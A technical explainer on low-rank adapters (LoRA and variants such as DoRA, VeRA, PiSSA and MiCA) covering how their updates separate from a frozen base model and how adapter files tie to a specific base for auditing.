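# Low-rank adapters as separable updates to a frozen language model

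## What a low-rank adapter is and why it can be kept apart from the model

A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes how a language model behaves without changing the model's own numbers. Engineers train the adapter on new material, save it as a separate file and load it alongside the model when they want the new behaviour. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft developed it in *LoRA* (2021) because retraining all of a very large model for each new task had become too expensive.

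### Weights, fine-tuning and the frozen model

A language model computes which words are likely to come next in a text. It represents the text as lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which mostly multiplies the lists by large grids of numbers called matrices. The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model in the Microsoft experiments, has 175 billion weights.

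Fine-tuning resumes this process on a smaller and narrower body of text, such as pairs of questions and database queries, to make a general model better at one job. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Developers normally do all this before release, and afterwards the weights stay frozen, meaning they no longer change. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, points out that a user who praises a chatbot's answer does not alter its weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual order of events for an imaginary coding assistant. Its developers train it on code up to a cutoff date, freeze the weights, evaluate it for safety and capabilities, and deploy it. Users then work with the same frozen model for months.

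Continual learning would do away with that order, since the model would keep updating while it serves users. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites the weights that earlier tasks relied on. Another is the loss of certification. A released model's benchmark reports, safety reviews by people paid to attack it, integration tests and any outside sign-off all apply to one specific set of weights, so they no longer cover the model once those weights change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating released models, ranks this loss above computing time as the main constraint on learning after deployment.

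Adapters partly avoid both obstacles. The developer leaves the released weights unchanged and stores the new learning in separate parameters. The frozen model serves as the base model, and each update is an adapter trained on top of it.

### The formula and the two paths

Take one weight matrix of the base model, W₀, with d rows and k columns. It turns an input list x of k numbers into an output list h of d numbers, by the multiplication h = W₀x. LoRA puts the following matrix in its place:

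W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

| Symbol | Shape | Role |
|---|---|---|
| W₀ | d × k | base weights, frozen |
| A | r × k | trained; starts with random values |
| B | d × r | trained; starts at zero |
| α/r | a single number | scaling factor, which the developer sets |

The adapter's rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. The product BA has d rows and k columns, the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added entry by entry. The added term, (α/r)BA, is the weight difference ΔW.

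While the adapter is active, nobody has to compute W itself. The input takes two paths at once. On the first, the base model multiplies x by W₀ as it always did. On the second, A squeezes the k numbers of x down to r numbers, B expands those r numbers to d, and the software multiplies the result by α/r. The layer then adds the two outputs:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

For example, let W₀ be the 3 × 3 matrix that returns its input unchanged, let r = 1 and α = 1, and let B be the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (2, 0, 1). For the input (1, 1, 1), the base path gives (1, 1, 1). On the adapter path, A reduces the input to the number 3, and B turns that into (3, 6, 0). The sum is (4, 7, 1). If the software skips the adapter path, the output is (1, 1, 1) again, because the calculation never changed W₀.

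B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the adapted model begins training with exactly the same output as the base model. The first step changes only B, because the gradient for A is multiplied by B, which is still zero. If A also started at zero, neither matrix would ever change.

The factor α/r keeps early updates roughly the same size whatever rank the developer picks. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each one column of B times one row of A, and on the first step every piece has the same expected update. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, whose expected value does not depend on r. In the company's runs, the learning curves for different ranks were so close together early in training that its researchers suspected a bug.

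### Rank and singular values

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. In the small example, BA has the rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). All three are multiples of (2, 0, 1), so the rank is 1 and every output is a multiple of (1, 2, 0). BA has nine entries, but the six numbers in B and A, three in each, determine all of them.

Any matrix can be split into a sum of rank-1 pieces at right angles to one another, each with a strength called its singular value. The number of non-zero singular values equals the rank. The example matrix has one, equal to 5. It makes any input along (2, 0, 1) five times longer and sends any input at right angles to that direction to zero. An adapter of rank 16 can have at most 16 non-zero singular values per matrix, whatever its training data contained. Base weight matrices typically have full rank, so one with 4,096 rows and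 4,096 columns would have 4,096 non-zero singular values.

### Small size and its price

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has two factors, A and B, with 4096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the matrix. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes about 260 kilobytes and the matrix about 34 megabytes. In general, a rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) numbers, compared with d × k in the matrix. The saving shrinks as the rank rises, and at rank 2,048 the adapter in this example is as large as the matrix.

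An adapter is usually an even smaller fraction of a whole model than of a single matrix, because developers may adapt only some of the matrices. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in each layer at rank 4, which produced a 35-megabyte file for a 350-gigabyte model. A hundred adapted versions take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need 35 terabytes.

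Early evidence suggested that so few numbers can hold a useful update. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained 200 numbers, projected at random into all the weights of the language model RoBERTa. This reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at recognising paraphrases. The result led the Microsoft group to guess that the weight difference has low rank. They tested the guess by training GPT-3 to translate questions into database queries. Rank 1 scored 73.4% and rank 64 scored 73.5%, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, with noise of about half a point either way. They reasoned that retraining the whole model could well beat a small rank if the new task were in a language the model had never trained on.

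Thinking Machines later tested the limit more systematically, with ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning examples, but trained less efficiently on datasets too large for the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, where the model gets only a score for each attempt, rank 1 was enough. The company's explanation is that the scores carry little information relative to the adapter's size. If each score is worth one bit, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-weight model has about three million parameters. LoRA therefore suits a deployed model that receives modest corrections much better than one that has to absorb a large new body of text.

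A LoRA-tuned model and a fully fine-tuned model can get the same test score and still have changed differently inside. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the strongest directions of the tuned matrices with those of the originals. LoRA-tuned matrices contained strong new directions with no close counterpart in the base model, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning made smaller adjustments to existing directions. Intruder dimensions were absent in one test at rank 2,048. An auditor who knows how full fine-tuning tends to change a model therefore cannot assume that an adapter with the same test score changes it in the same way.

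### Three conditions for keeping the update apart

Additive separability means that the tuned weights equal the unchanged base weights plus a term computed from the adapter file alone. Standard LoRA has this property if three conditions hold.

For an adapter to be kept separate, the base weights must not change before or during training. LoRA training updates only A and B, and anyone can check that the base weights are unchanged by comparing the model's files before and after. Some variants do change them. For example, Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation for the company's adapter-training library, describes an initialisation method called OLoRA that alters the base weights before training. An adapter trained that way fits the altered base model, not the original that other people have.

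The update ΔW must also be added to the frozen weights. Because ΔW is then the same matrix for every input, leaving it out of the sum removes the update, and an inspector can examine it without running the model. The sum holds only within each layer. Layers also contain nonlinear steps, and each layer works on the output of the one before. From the second adapted layer onwards, the frozen weights receive an input that earlier adapters have changed. The final output is therefore not the base model's output plus a separate contribution from the adapter, and an inspector cannot read the change in behaviour directly from the change in weights.

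Finally, the file must contain everything that training changed. Hugging Face's library lets a developer train other parts of the model alongside A and B, such as the constant offsets that some layers add to their outputs, or a whole output layer. If the file leaves those parts out, A and B alone do not reproduce the model the developer tested. The scaling factor must also be saved with A and B, because a wrong α makes every entry of ΔW too large or too small by the same proportion.

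Full fine-tuning also produces a weight difference, since anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. But that difference is as large as the model, 350 gigabytes in the case of GPT-3, and its rank is not limited. Bottleneck adapters, which are older than LoRA, come closer to meeting these conditions. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small new layers into BERT, a Google language model. Each layer compresses its input, applies a non-linear function and expands the result again. Across a standard set of language tasks, the adapted models averaged 80.0 points against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with new parameters equal to 3.6% of the model per task. The researchers trained some small normalisation layers and the final classifier afresh for each task, and kept the rest of the original network frozen. Such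 an update fits in its own file, but no fixed ΔW can represent it, because the new layers sit in the middle of the computation and their non-linear step makes the update's effect depend on the input. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library for these methods, uses the word "adapter" for the whole family, including methods that retrain a subset of the original weights and so break the first condition.

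### What separation allows, and what ends it

With all three conditions met, an operator can do four things with an update that are hard to do with a retrained model. The operator can store it, because each update is a small file and a new one does not overwrite the last. Storing updates separately can help prevent forgetting. In *Latent-LoRA*, Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026) taught a model fifteen language tasks in sequence. A baseline that kept training a single adapter lost about 48 points on earlier tasks in one ordering. Their method, which saves a frozen adapter for each task and estimates from the input which ones to use, lost almost nothing. Freezing the adapters was not enough on its own, since an older method that also froze them but applied all of them to every input lost about 17 points.

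The operator can also inspect the update by computing ΔW from the file and measuring it, or swap it for another while the base model stays in the server's memory. The operator can also detach the adapter, so that inputs take only the base path. This restores the exact weights that the earlier test reports and sign-offs cover. With the adapter attached, those documents cover only the base model, so the combination needs its own tests.

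Merging an adapter into the model gives up this separation. The operator computes W₀ + (α/r)BA once and stores the result in place of W₀, which makes the model faster to run than it would be with a separate adapter. Hu and colleagues timed the language model GPT-2 on single short inputs and found that bottleneck adapters added 21% to 30% to the time for one pass, while LoRA with merged weights added nothing. A LoRA adapter that stays separate still has a second path to compute, so it can't match that speed. After the merge, the server holds one matrix of 16,777,216 numbers, and nothing in it marks which part came from the base model and which from the update.

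## How LoRA variants change what can be separated

An operator can lose the separation between base model and update without merging them, if the developer trained with a method that resembles LoRA but breaks one of its three conditions. Researchers have published many such variants since 2021, mostly to improve accuracy or shrink files, and developers can select several of them in Hugging Face's library by changing one setting from standard LoRA. Two adapter files can list the same matrices and rank but still need different handling.

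Four questions settle how far a variant's update stands apart from the base model:

- Does training leave the base weights unchanged, so that detaching the adapter restores the released model?
- Is the file enough to compute ΔW, without the base weights or anything else?
- Does r still cap the rank of ΔW?
- Can an operator add two adapters, so that each contributes the same ΔW as it does alone?

Standard LoRA's update can be separated from the frozen weights because ΔW is exactly (α/r)BA. The sum of two rank-r updates has rank at most 2r.

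### A different scale or a different rank per layer

Rank-stabilised LoRA (rsLoRA) differs from standard LoRA only in multiplying BA by α/√r instead of α/r. If the r pieces that make up BA point in unrelated directions, the size of their sum grows roughly with √r. Dividing by r therefore shrinks the adapter's contribution as the rank rises, while dividing by √r keeps it steady. Hugging Face credits the change with stabilising the adapters and making high ranks more useful.

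rsLoRA changes none of the four answers, but the adapter's settings have to record which scaling rule applies. At r = 16 and α = 16, the standard scale α/r is 1 and the rsLoRA scale α/√r is 4. Software that used the standard rule for an rsLoRA adapter would apply the update at a quarter of its intended strength, or an eighth at rank 64. Inspecting the matrices A and B would not reveal the mistake, because they have the same shapes under both rules.

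AdaLoRA, which dates from 2023, lets the rank differ from one weight matrix to the next. It writes the update in a form close to the singular value decomposition:

ΔW = PΛQ

In AdaLoRA, the update is ΔW = PΛQ, where P has r columns, Q has r rows, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of r strengths. A penalty during training keeps the columns of P nearly orthogonal to one another, and likewise the rows of Q, so the strengths come close to being the singular values of ΔW. The training program scores how much each strength matters to the model's error and sets the least useful ones to zero. This distributes a fixed total rank to the matrices where it matters most, so one matrix might end with rank 14 and another with rank 2. No matrix can exceed its starting rank. An operator can convert the result into an ordinary adapter by setting B = PΛ and A = Q.

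A single stated rank does not describe such a file, nor does it describe some ordinary LoRA adapters. Hugging Face's library lets developers set a separate rank and α for any layer they name. It also offers EVA (explained variance adaptation), an initialisation that analyses each layer's inputs and moves rank between layers accordingly. With Hugging Face's recommended setting, a layer can end up with rank 2r. The shapes of A and B therefore give each layer's actual rank, while the r in the settings is only a default.

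### VeRA and the random matrices it depends on

*VeRA* (2023), short for vector-based random matrix adaptation, makes the update much smaller by not training A or B at all. The software fills both with random numbers, freezes them and shares them between layers. Training changes only two short lists per matrix. One list, c, has r entries and scales the inner dimension between A and B. The other, b, has one entry per output and scales the outputs:

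ΔW = diag(b) · B · diag(c) · A

Here diag(b) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of b on its diagonal. The list b starts at zero, as B does in LoRA. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, b and c together hold 4,112 numbers, about 3% of the 131,072 in a LoRA adapter. Raising the rank by one adds one trained number.

The base weights stay unchanged and r still caps the rank, but the file is complete only if it includes the random matrices or a reliable way to regenerate them. Suppose the frozen matrices are the column B = (1, 2, 0) and the row A = (2, 0, 1), and training gives the scaling factors b = (1, ½, 1) and c = 1. Then ΔW has the rows (2, 0, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). If another machine generates A = (0, 1, 1) instead, the same four trained numbers give the rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and this different update would normally load without an error. A stored seed prevents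 this only if both machines run the same random-number generator in the same way, so it is safer to store the matrices once and record their hash.

Two VeRA adapters can be added like any others. If they share the same A, their sum also has rank at most r, because it equals a d × r matrix times A.

VeRA's developers wanted a smaller file than LoRA's at similar accuracy. A later variant, *PVeRA* (2025), learns a probability distribution over updates. The distribution's mean can be merged into the weights by addition, as VeRA's update can. The method also allows the software to draw updates at random from the distribution, in which case there is no fixed ΔW to inspect.

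### DoRA and the learned lengths

*DoRA* (2024), short for weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, also freezes W₀ and trains A and B, but it trains a length for each column of the weight matrix as well. It adds BA to W₀, divides each column of the result by its current length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and multiplies it by the learned length. According to *ChainDoRA* (2026), DoRA learns lengths separately because full fine-tuning and LoRA were observed to change the lengths and directions of the weights in different patterns, and separate lengths give a low-rank adapter more freedom to follow full fine-tuning.

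A small example with r = 1 and a scale of 1 shows what this does to ΔW.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights W₀ | (3, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Adapter product BA | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| W₀ + BA | (3, 4), length 5 | (1, 1), length √2 |
| Learned length | 10 | √2 |
| Tuned matrix | (6, 8) | (1, 1) |
| ΔW = tuned matrix − W₀ | (3, 4) | (0, 1) |

BA has rank 1, but ΔW has rank 2, the most a 2 by 2 matrix can have. The extra rank comes from W₀ itself. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds, for each column, the learned length divided by the actual length. In the example its entries are 2 and 1. Then

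ΔW = W₀(D − I) + BA·D

where I is the identity matrix. The second term has rank at most r. The first is the base matrix with each column multiplied by its own factor, and if most of the factors are non-zero it can have full rank. A rank-16 DoRA adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix can therefore produce a ΔW with 4,096 non-zero singular values.

DoRA still detaches cleanly, because the software stores W₀ unchanged. In PyTorch's published code for a DoRA layer, the adapter consists of A, B and the list of lengths, and a disabled layer returns the output of the base weights. But DoRA lacks additive separability, because measuring ΔW requires the exact W₀ as well as the adapter file. A second base matrix with the columns (0, 5) and (1, 0) has the same column lengths as the one in the earlier example. On this base, the same adapter file gives a ΔW with the columns (0, 5) and (0, 1), instead of (3,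 4) and (0, 1). A LoRA file would give the same ΔW on both bases.

#### Columns in the papers, rows in the code

The papers describe DoRA as learning one length per column of the weight matrix. *BiDoRA* (2024) gives k lengths for a matrix with d rows and k columns, and *BoRA* (2024) notes that DoRA's lengths affect only the columns. In a layer written as h = W₀x, each column corresponds to one input. Common software instead learns one length per output. Bakshi (2025), in *DoRA's Magnitude Vector*, compared two implementations line by line. A teaching version by the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka had 784 lengths for a layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs, one per input. Hugging Face's library had 192 lengths for a layer with 576 inputs and 192 outputs, one per output, although a comment in the code describes the calculation as "column-wise". *Scaling DoRA* (Zelenin and Zhuravlyova,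 2026) confirms that Hugging Face's library and PyTorch's torchtune both use one length per output row.

Part of the confusion comes from how models store their matrices. Some, including GPT-2, store them transposed, so a column in memory is a row in the formula. For most matrices, mixing up the two would cause an error because the number of lengths would not match. But a square matrix has as many rows as columns, so the software could load the file without an error. If it read the lengths in the example as row lengths, the tuned matrix would have the rows (9.49, 3.16) and (1.37, 0.34) instead of the correct (6, 1) and (8, 1). The rank argument holds for both rows and columns, so the four answers do not depend on which one the lengths describe.

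Using rows has a practical advantage. The layer can compute the base output W₀x as usual and then correct each output with its own factor, g, which is the learned length divided by the actual one:

correction = g × (adapter output) + (g − 1) × (base output)

With column lengths, the factors would have to act on the input before it reached W₀, so the base output could not be reused.

#### What the lengths cost at run time

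Computing g requires the length of every row of W₀ + BA. Zelenin and Zhuravlyova examined six widely used training frameworks and found that all of them first build the full matrix BA, either directly or through Hugging Face's library. For a matrix with 8,192 inputs, the calculation takes about 512 megabytes of temporary memory. They avoided building the full matrix by expanding the squared length into three terms: the squared length of the base row, twice the overlap between the base row and the adapter row, and the squared length of the adapter row. Together with a faster routine for the correction, this made inference 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast as Hugging Face's version on six models of 8 to 32 billion weights at rank 384. Their software still recomputes the lengths on every pass. After training, the formula's inputs stay the same between requests, so a server could compute the lengths once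 and keep them.

The same work describes two ways a single DoRA file can produce different models. One is rounding. In a rank-128 adapter for a seven-billion-weight model, the values of g clustered around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.0015. The 16-bit format bf16, common on GPUs, is too coarse to distinguish any of them from exactly 1. Software that computed g − 1 in that format would always get zero, and the part of ΔW that comes from W₀ would vanish. Zelenin and Zhuravlyova do this step in 32 bits to prevent that. The narrow spread of g also suggests that the full-rank part of a DoRA update is usually a small adjustment spread thinly over the matrix, at least in adapters like this one.

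DoRA implementations also differ in the formula they use for embedding layers, which turn words into lists of numbers. Zelenin and Zhuravlyova found that Hugging Face's library omits the term (g − 1) × (base output). Their own version includes it, and they warn that adapters trained without it may need retraining or a compatibility mode. An auditor who has to reproduce a DoRA-tuned model should therefore record the software version along with the adapter file.

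#### Adding two DoRA adapters

Two DoRA updates add only if the software computes each ΔW against the original W₀ and then sums them. Applying one adapter on top of the other's result can give the wrong answer even when one of them is untrained. An untrained DoRA adapter has BA = 0 and learned lengths equal to those of the base columns, which are 5 and 1 in the example, so it leaves the base model unchanged. Applied to the tuned matrix with columns (6, 8) and (1, 1), however, it resets the lengths to 5 and 1 and returns (3, 4) and (0.71, 0.71). This undoes most of the other adapter's update, which would have remained intact if the untrained adapter had been applied first.

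#### Accuracy

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Official PyTorch implementation of DoRA*, report average scores over eight commonsense-reasoning tests. At rank 32, DoRA beat LoRA by 78.4% to 76.3% on LLaMA-7B, by 79.7% to 77.6% on LLaMA2-7B and by 85.2% to 80.8% on LLaMA3-8B. DoRA at rank 16 also beat LoRA at rank 32 on all three models. But on one test of social reasoning, LLaMA2-7B scored 76.0% with DoRA at rank 32 and 79.5% with LoRA. The developers advise users to retune settings such as the learning rate for DoRA, so a gain of two points may not appear if users switch from LoRA without retuning.

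### PiSSA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA

A standard LoRA adapter begins with no information about the model because B starts at zero. PiSSA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA start both matrices from informative values to speed up training. Their initial product B₀A₀ is not zero, and adding it to W₀ would change the model before training begins. These methods therefore subtract B₀A₀ from the base weights first, so that the altered base plus the initial adapter equals the published model when training starts.

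They differ in where B₀A₀ comes from:

- PiSSA takes the r strongest singular directions of W₀. According to Hugging Face, the exact calculation can take several minutes for a model, and an approximate one takes seconds.
- OLoRA takes its starting matrices from a QR decomposition, which splits W₀ into a matrix with columns at right angles and a triangular matrix.
- LoRA-GA runs a small number of training batches, typically 64 to 128, estimates the direction in which full fine-tuning would move the weights, and uses a low-rank approximation of it.

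In a PiSSA example with r = 1, the strongest direction of W₀ has strength 4.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Published base W₀ | (4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Part removed, B₀A₀ | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Altered base | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Adapter after training, BA | (4, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Tuned matrix (altered base + BA) | (4, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Mistake: published base + BA | (8, 2) | (2, 2) |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make because the raw file contains an ordinary-looking A and B. But BA includes the part removed from the base, so adding it to the published base counts the strength of 4 twice. If the server holds the altered base, switching the adapter off leaves an untested model without its strongest direction. To get the released model back, the operator has to reload the published weights.

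#### Conversion to an ordinary adapter

The fix is to compute the true difference from the published base. The tuned matrix is W₀ − B₀A₀ + BA, so

ΔW = BA − B₀A₀

In the example, ΔW has rows (0, 2) and (2, 1), and adding it to the published base gives the correct tuned matrix. Hugging Face provides a function that performs this subtraction for PiSSA, OLoRA and the related method CorDA, and advises developers to save LoRA-GA adapters in converted form as well.

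The software can store the result in the ordinary file format without forming the full matrix. It places B and −B₀ side by side as a new B with 2r columns, and stacks A on top of A₀ as a new A with 2r rows. Multiplying them gives BA − B₀A₀. Each product has rank at most r, so their difference can have rank up to 2r. It does in the example, because r is 1 and the rows (0, 2) and (2, 1) are independent. The converted file is twice as large, and its α must double with the rank to keep α/r the same. If the training notes list rank 16 but the file has rank 32, this conversion may be the reason.

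Conversion requires A₀ and B₀, so the developer has to save them before training starts. Someone who has lost them can recompute them from the published weights for PiSSA and OLoRA, although approximate PiSSA may not give exactly the same matrices twice. LoRA-GA's starting values depend on the training batches, so nobody can reconstruct them without those batches.

Two raw PiSSA adapters of the same rank share the same altered base, so a server that holds that base could switch between them but not add them, because each contains its own copy of the part removed from the base. After conversion, the server can add them normally.

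Training the base layers' bias terms alongside an adapter also changes the base model, whatever the initialisation. Hugging Face warns that disabling the adapter then won't restore the base model's output.

Hugging Face says that PiSSA and OLoRA train faster and reach better final performance than LoRA, and that LoRA-GA trains faster. Those summaries include no measurements, so they don't show whether an accuracy advantage would justify the extra conversion step. Developers who want a structured initialization without that step can use the library's "orthogonal" option, which resembles OLoRA but leaves the base weights unchanged.

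### MiCA, which leaves the base alone

Rüdiger and Raschka (2026), in *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, also start from the singular value decomposition of W₀, but they set B to the r output directions with the smallest singular values. Their method, minor component adaptation (MiCA), trains only A. Since A starts at zero, BA does too, and nothing has to be subtracted from the base weights. They argue that the weakest directions carry little of what the model already knows, so new facts can go there with less interference.

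The four answers are the same for MiCA as for LoRA, provided the file includes B as well as the trained A. If it holds only A, the user has to recompute B from the base weights. MiCA also allows a check that LoRA does not, because every column of ΔW must be a combination of the r weakest output directions of W₀. A file that fails this check is not a MiCA adapter for that base model. The restriction applies only to the directions the update can write to, not to its size or the inputs it responds to. Two MiCA adapters with the same rank and base model share one set of output directions, so their sum still has rank at most r.

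Rüdiger and Raschka tested how well MiCA teaches a model new knowledge by training on ten OpenAI blog posts and paraphrases of them, thirty texts in all, and asking 300 multiple-choice questions about the content. Averaged over eight runs, Llama-2-7B scored 61.3% with MiCA, 58.3% with LoRA and 56.2% with no training on the posts. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.6%, 73.9% and 72.9%, respectively. To check whether MiCA's use of the weakest directions mattered, they repeated the Qwen experiment with other fixed directions. Accuracy was 74.2% with the strongest directions, 1.4 points below MiCA, and 73.8% with random ones, about the same as LoRA.

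The gap was larger when Llama-2-7B was trained on a 300-page history book in German. MiCA scored 39.2%, against 29.4% for LoRA, 30.4% for full fine-tuning and 27.4% for the untrained model. The paper's headline claim of an improvement of up to 5.9 times is the ratio of MiCA's gain over the untrained model to LoRA's. The test had 102 questions with four options each, so MiCA answered about 40 correctly, LoRA 30 and the untrained model 28. The ratio therefore compares about twelve extra correct answers with two. According to the paper, MiCA is not designed for teaching a model to follow instructions and has not been tested on models larger than about seven billion weights.

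They trained each adapter on the version of the model from before its chat training, then attached it to the chat version. This is possible because ΔW is a fixed matrix that can be added to either version, though the two must be close enough for the update to keep its effect. For MiCA, Hugging Face instead recommends merging the adapter into the pre-chat model and then doing the chat training on the merged weights, so the update is no longer separate by the time the model is released.

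### Running the variants on a server

All of these methods except DoRA can be stored as an ordinary A and B with a scale. AdaLoRA's P and Λ multiply together to give B. VeRA's scaling lists multiply into its random matrices, though the file is then no longer small. PiSSA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA convert at rank 2r, and rsLoRA and MiCA already have the right form. A server that accepts LoRA files needs no special code for these adapters if it accepts their rank and applies the right scale. The serving program vLLM can apply such adapters request by request, as vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains. NVIDIA lists adapter loading in its Dynamo serving framework as supported with vLLM, experimental with the SGLang engine and unsupported with TensorRT-LLM.

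DoRA updates have no exact equivalent in the standard LoRA format because their ΔW can have full rank. The operator needs to use a server with code for DoRA's learned lengths, store a ΔW as large as the base matrix, or merge the update into the base weights. Hugging Face's library can run DoRA, but not when requests in the same batch use different adapters. Hugging Face recommends merging DoRA weights for inference because DoRA otherwise requires extra computation. Merging keeps DoRA's accuracy and restores full speed, but the operator no longer has a separate update to detach.

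The table gives the answers for each method. "As trained" means the raw A and B, before conversion.

| Method | Base weights unchanged? | ΔW from the file alone? | Rank of ΔW | Do two adapters add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Yes | Yes, with α | At most r | Yes |
| rsLoRA | Yes | Yes, with α and the √r setting | At most r | Yes, each with its own scale |
| AdaLoRA | Yes | Yes | Varies by matrix, up to the starting rank | Yes |
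| VeRA | Yes | Only with the random matrices or a reproducible seed | At most r | Yes |
| DoRA | Yes | No, it also needs W₀ | Up to full rank | Only if each ΔW is taken against W₀ |
| PiSSA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA, as trained | No | No, it also needs A₀ and B₀ | Up to 2r, though BA has at most r | No |
| PiSSA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA, converted | Yes, with the published base loaded | Yes | At most 2r | Yes |
| MiCA | Yes | Yes, if the file includes B | At most r | Yes |

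## What is in an adapter file and how it is tied to one base model

Whichever variant a developer trains, they usually share it as a small folder. The folder contains the update but not the base model, so its files must also identify that model.

### The two files that matter

According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, its adapter library, PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning), saves an adapter as three files: the trained matrices, the settings, and a README. Software needs only the first two to load the adapter. Other companies use the same layout. Thinking Machines, for example, offers a function that renames the matrices from its training service to match it.

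The matrices go into a file called adapter_model.safetensors, and each one's name gives its place in the model. For example, "base_model.model.encoder.layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A.weight" is the A matrix for the query weights in BERT's first layer. With default settings, a BERT adapter has an A and a B for two weight matrices in each of 12 layers. These 48 matrices hold 294,912 numbers and take up about 1.2 megabytes, compared with about 420 megabytes for BERT itself. A reviewer can list the names and shapes in seconds to see which layers the adapter changes.

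Some adapters come as adapter_model.bin instead. This format uses pickle, Python's way of storing program objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call any function on the computer that opens the file, so an attacker can hide a command that runs during loading. A safetensors file has a header with each matrix's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without executing anything from the file. This prevents hidden commands from running, but the weights may still have been trained to produce harmful behaviour.

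The settings are in adapter_config.json. These are the main entries for a sample BERT adapter:

| Setting | Sample value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| base_model_name_or_path | bert-base-uncased | Which base model to load |
| revision | null | Which version of that base model |
| target_modules | query, value | Which matrices get an A and a B |
| r | 8 | Default rank |
| lora_alpha | 8 | Default α |
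| rank_pattern, alpha_pattern | empty | Exceptions for particular layers |
| use_rslora | false | Whether the scale is α/r or α/√r |
| modules_to_save | null | Layers that the file stores whole |
| bias | none | Which offset terms training changed |

Only the target layers and the adapter type are required, and the software fills in defaults for the rest. Omitting r from the file for a rank-16 adapter is easy to catch, because the default of 8 will not match the shapes of A and B. A missing α is harder to notice, because the matrices load normally and the update runs at the wrong strength. Hugging Face advises people who convert files by hand to leave out settings they do not understand, such as use_rslora, but this is wrong for any adapter trained with rsLoRA.

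The pattern settings also require care because their keys are regular expressions, so one key can match several layers. In an example from Hugging Face's LoRA documentation, a model has three layers called "foo" at different depths. The key "foo" applies to all three, while "^foo" applies only to the outermost. A file could also set r = 8 and α = 8 as defaults but use alpha_pattern to set α to 800 for one layer, which would scale that layer's update at a hundred times the default.

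### What r does not cover

The largest changes that training makes outside A and B usually come from modules_to_save, which Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes as layers that are fully fine-tuned alongside the adapter. Developers often use it for the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next word. With a vocabulary of 32,000 entries and 4,096 numbers per entry, this layer has 131,072,000 weights, a thousand times as many as a rank-16 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The change to the layer can have rank up to 4,096, but the settings would still show r = 16.

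The file also stores these layers and any trained bias terms as complete replacements, so a reviewer must subtract the base model's versions to measure the change.

An adapter file can also hold weights for new vocabulary. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. A program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up a row of weights for each one in its embedding matrix. A developer can add tokens, such as markers for the start and end of a reasoning passage, and enlarge the matrix to fit them. The trainable_token_indices setting trains only the rows of the matrix the developer lists and saves them with the adapter. The list can include existing tokens, so an update can change how the model treats one ordinary word without changing the rows for other tokens.

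The library's save function writes three files, none of which is the tokenizer, so a developer who changed the tokenizer has to include it separately. If the user loads the original tokenizer instead, it will split a new marker into ordinary pieces, and the model will never use the row trained for that marker. A reviewer should compare any tokenizer in the folder with the base model's, since changing the tokenizer alters the model's input even if every weight stays the same.

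Two further settings change how the model runs. Layer replication builds a longer model by repeating some layers, for example making seven layers from five, with a separate adapter for each copy. Activated LoRA applies the adapter only from the last occurrence of a chosen token sequence onwards, so a server can reuse the base model's computation for the text before that point. The sequence is set in `alora_invocation_tokens`, and a test whose prompts never include it would run only the base model.

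A reviewer who looks only at r will miss other parts of the adapter. Listing every matrix name reveals the stored layers, biases and token rows, whose names do not end in lora_A.weight or lora_B.weight. Replication, activation sequences and scales appear only in the settings.

### Hashes and the exact base

If someone adds an adapter's ΔW to a different base W₀′, every adapted matrix differs by W₀′ − W₀ from the one the developer tested. Matrices that the adapter does not modify differ too. The software will still load the combination without an error as long as the shapes match.

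The base model's name is not enough to prevent this, because the model's owner can upload new weights under the same name. Hugging Face's loader reads the name from the settings, loads that model and applies the adapter to it. In the sample file the revision is null, so the loader takes the current version. To fix the version, a developer can enter a commit identifier there, which always refers to the same files. A branch name would refer to the new files after the owner uploads them.

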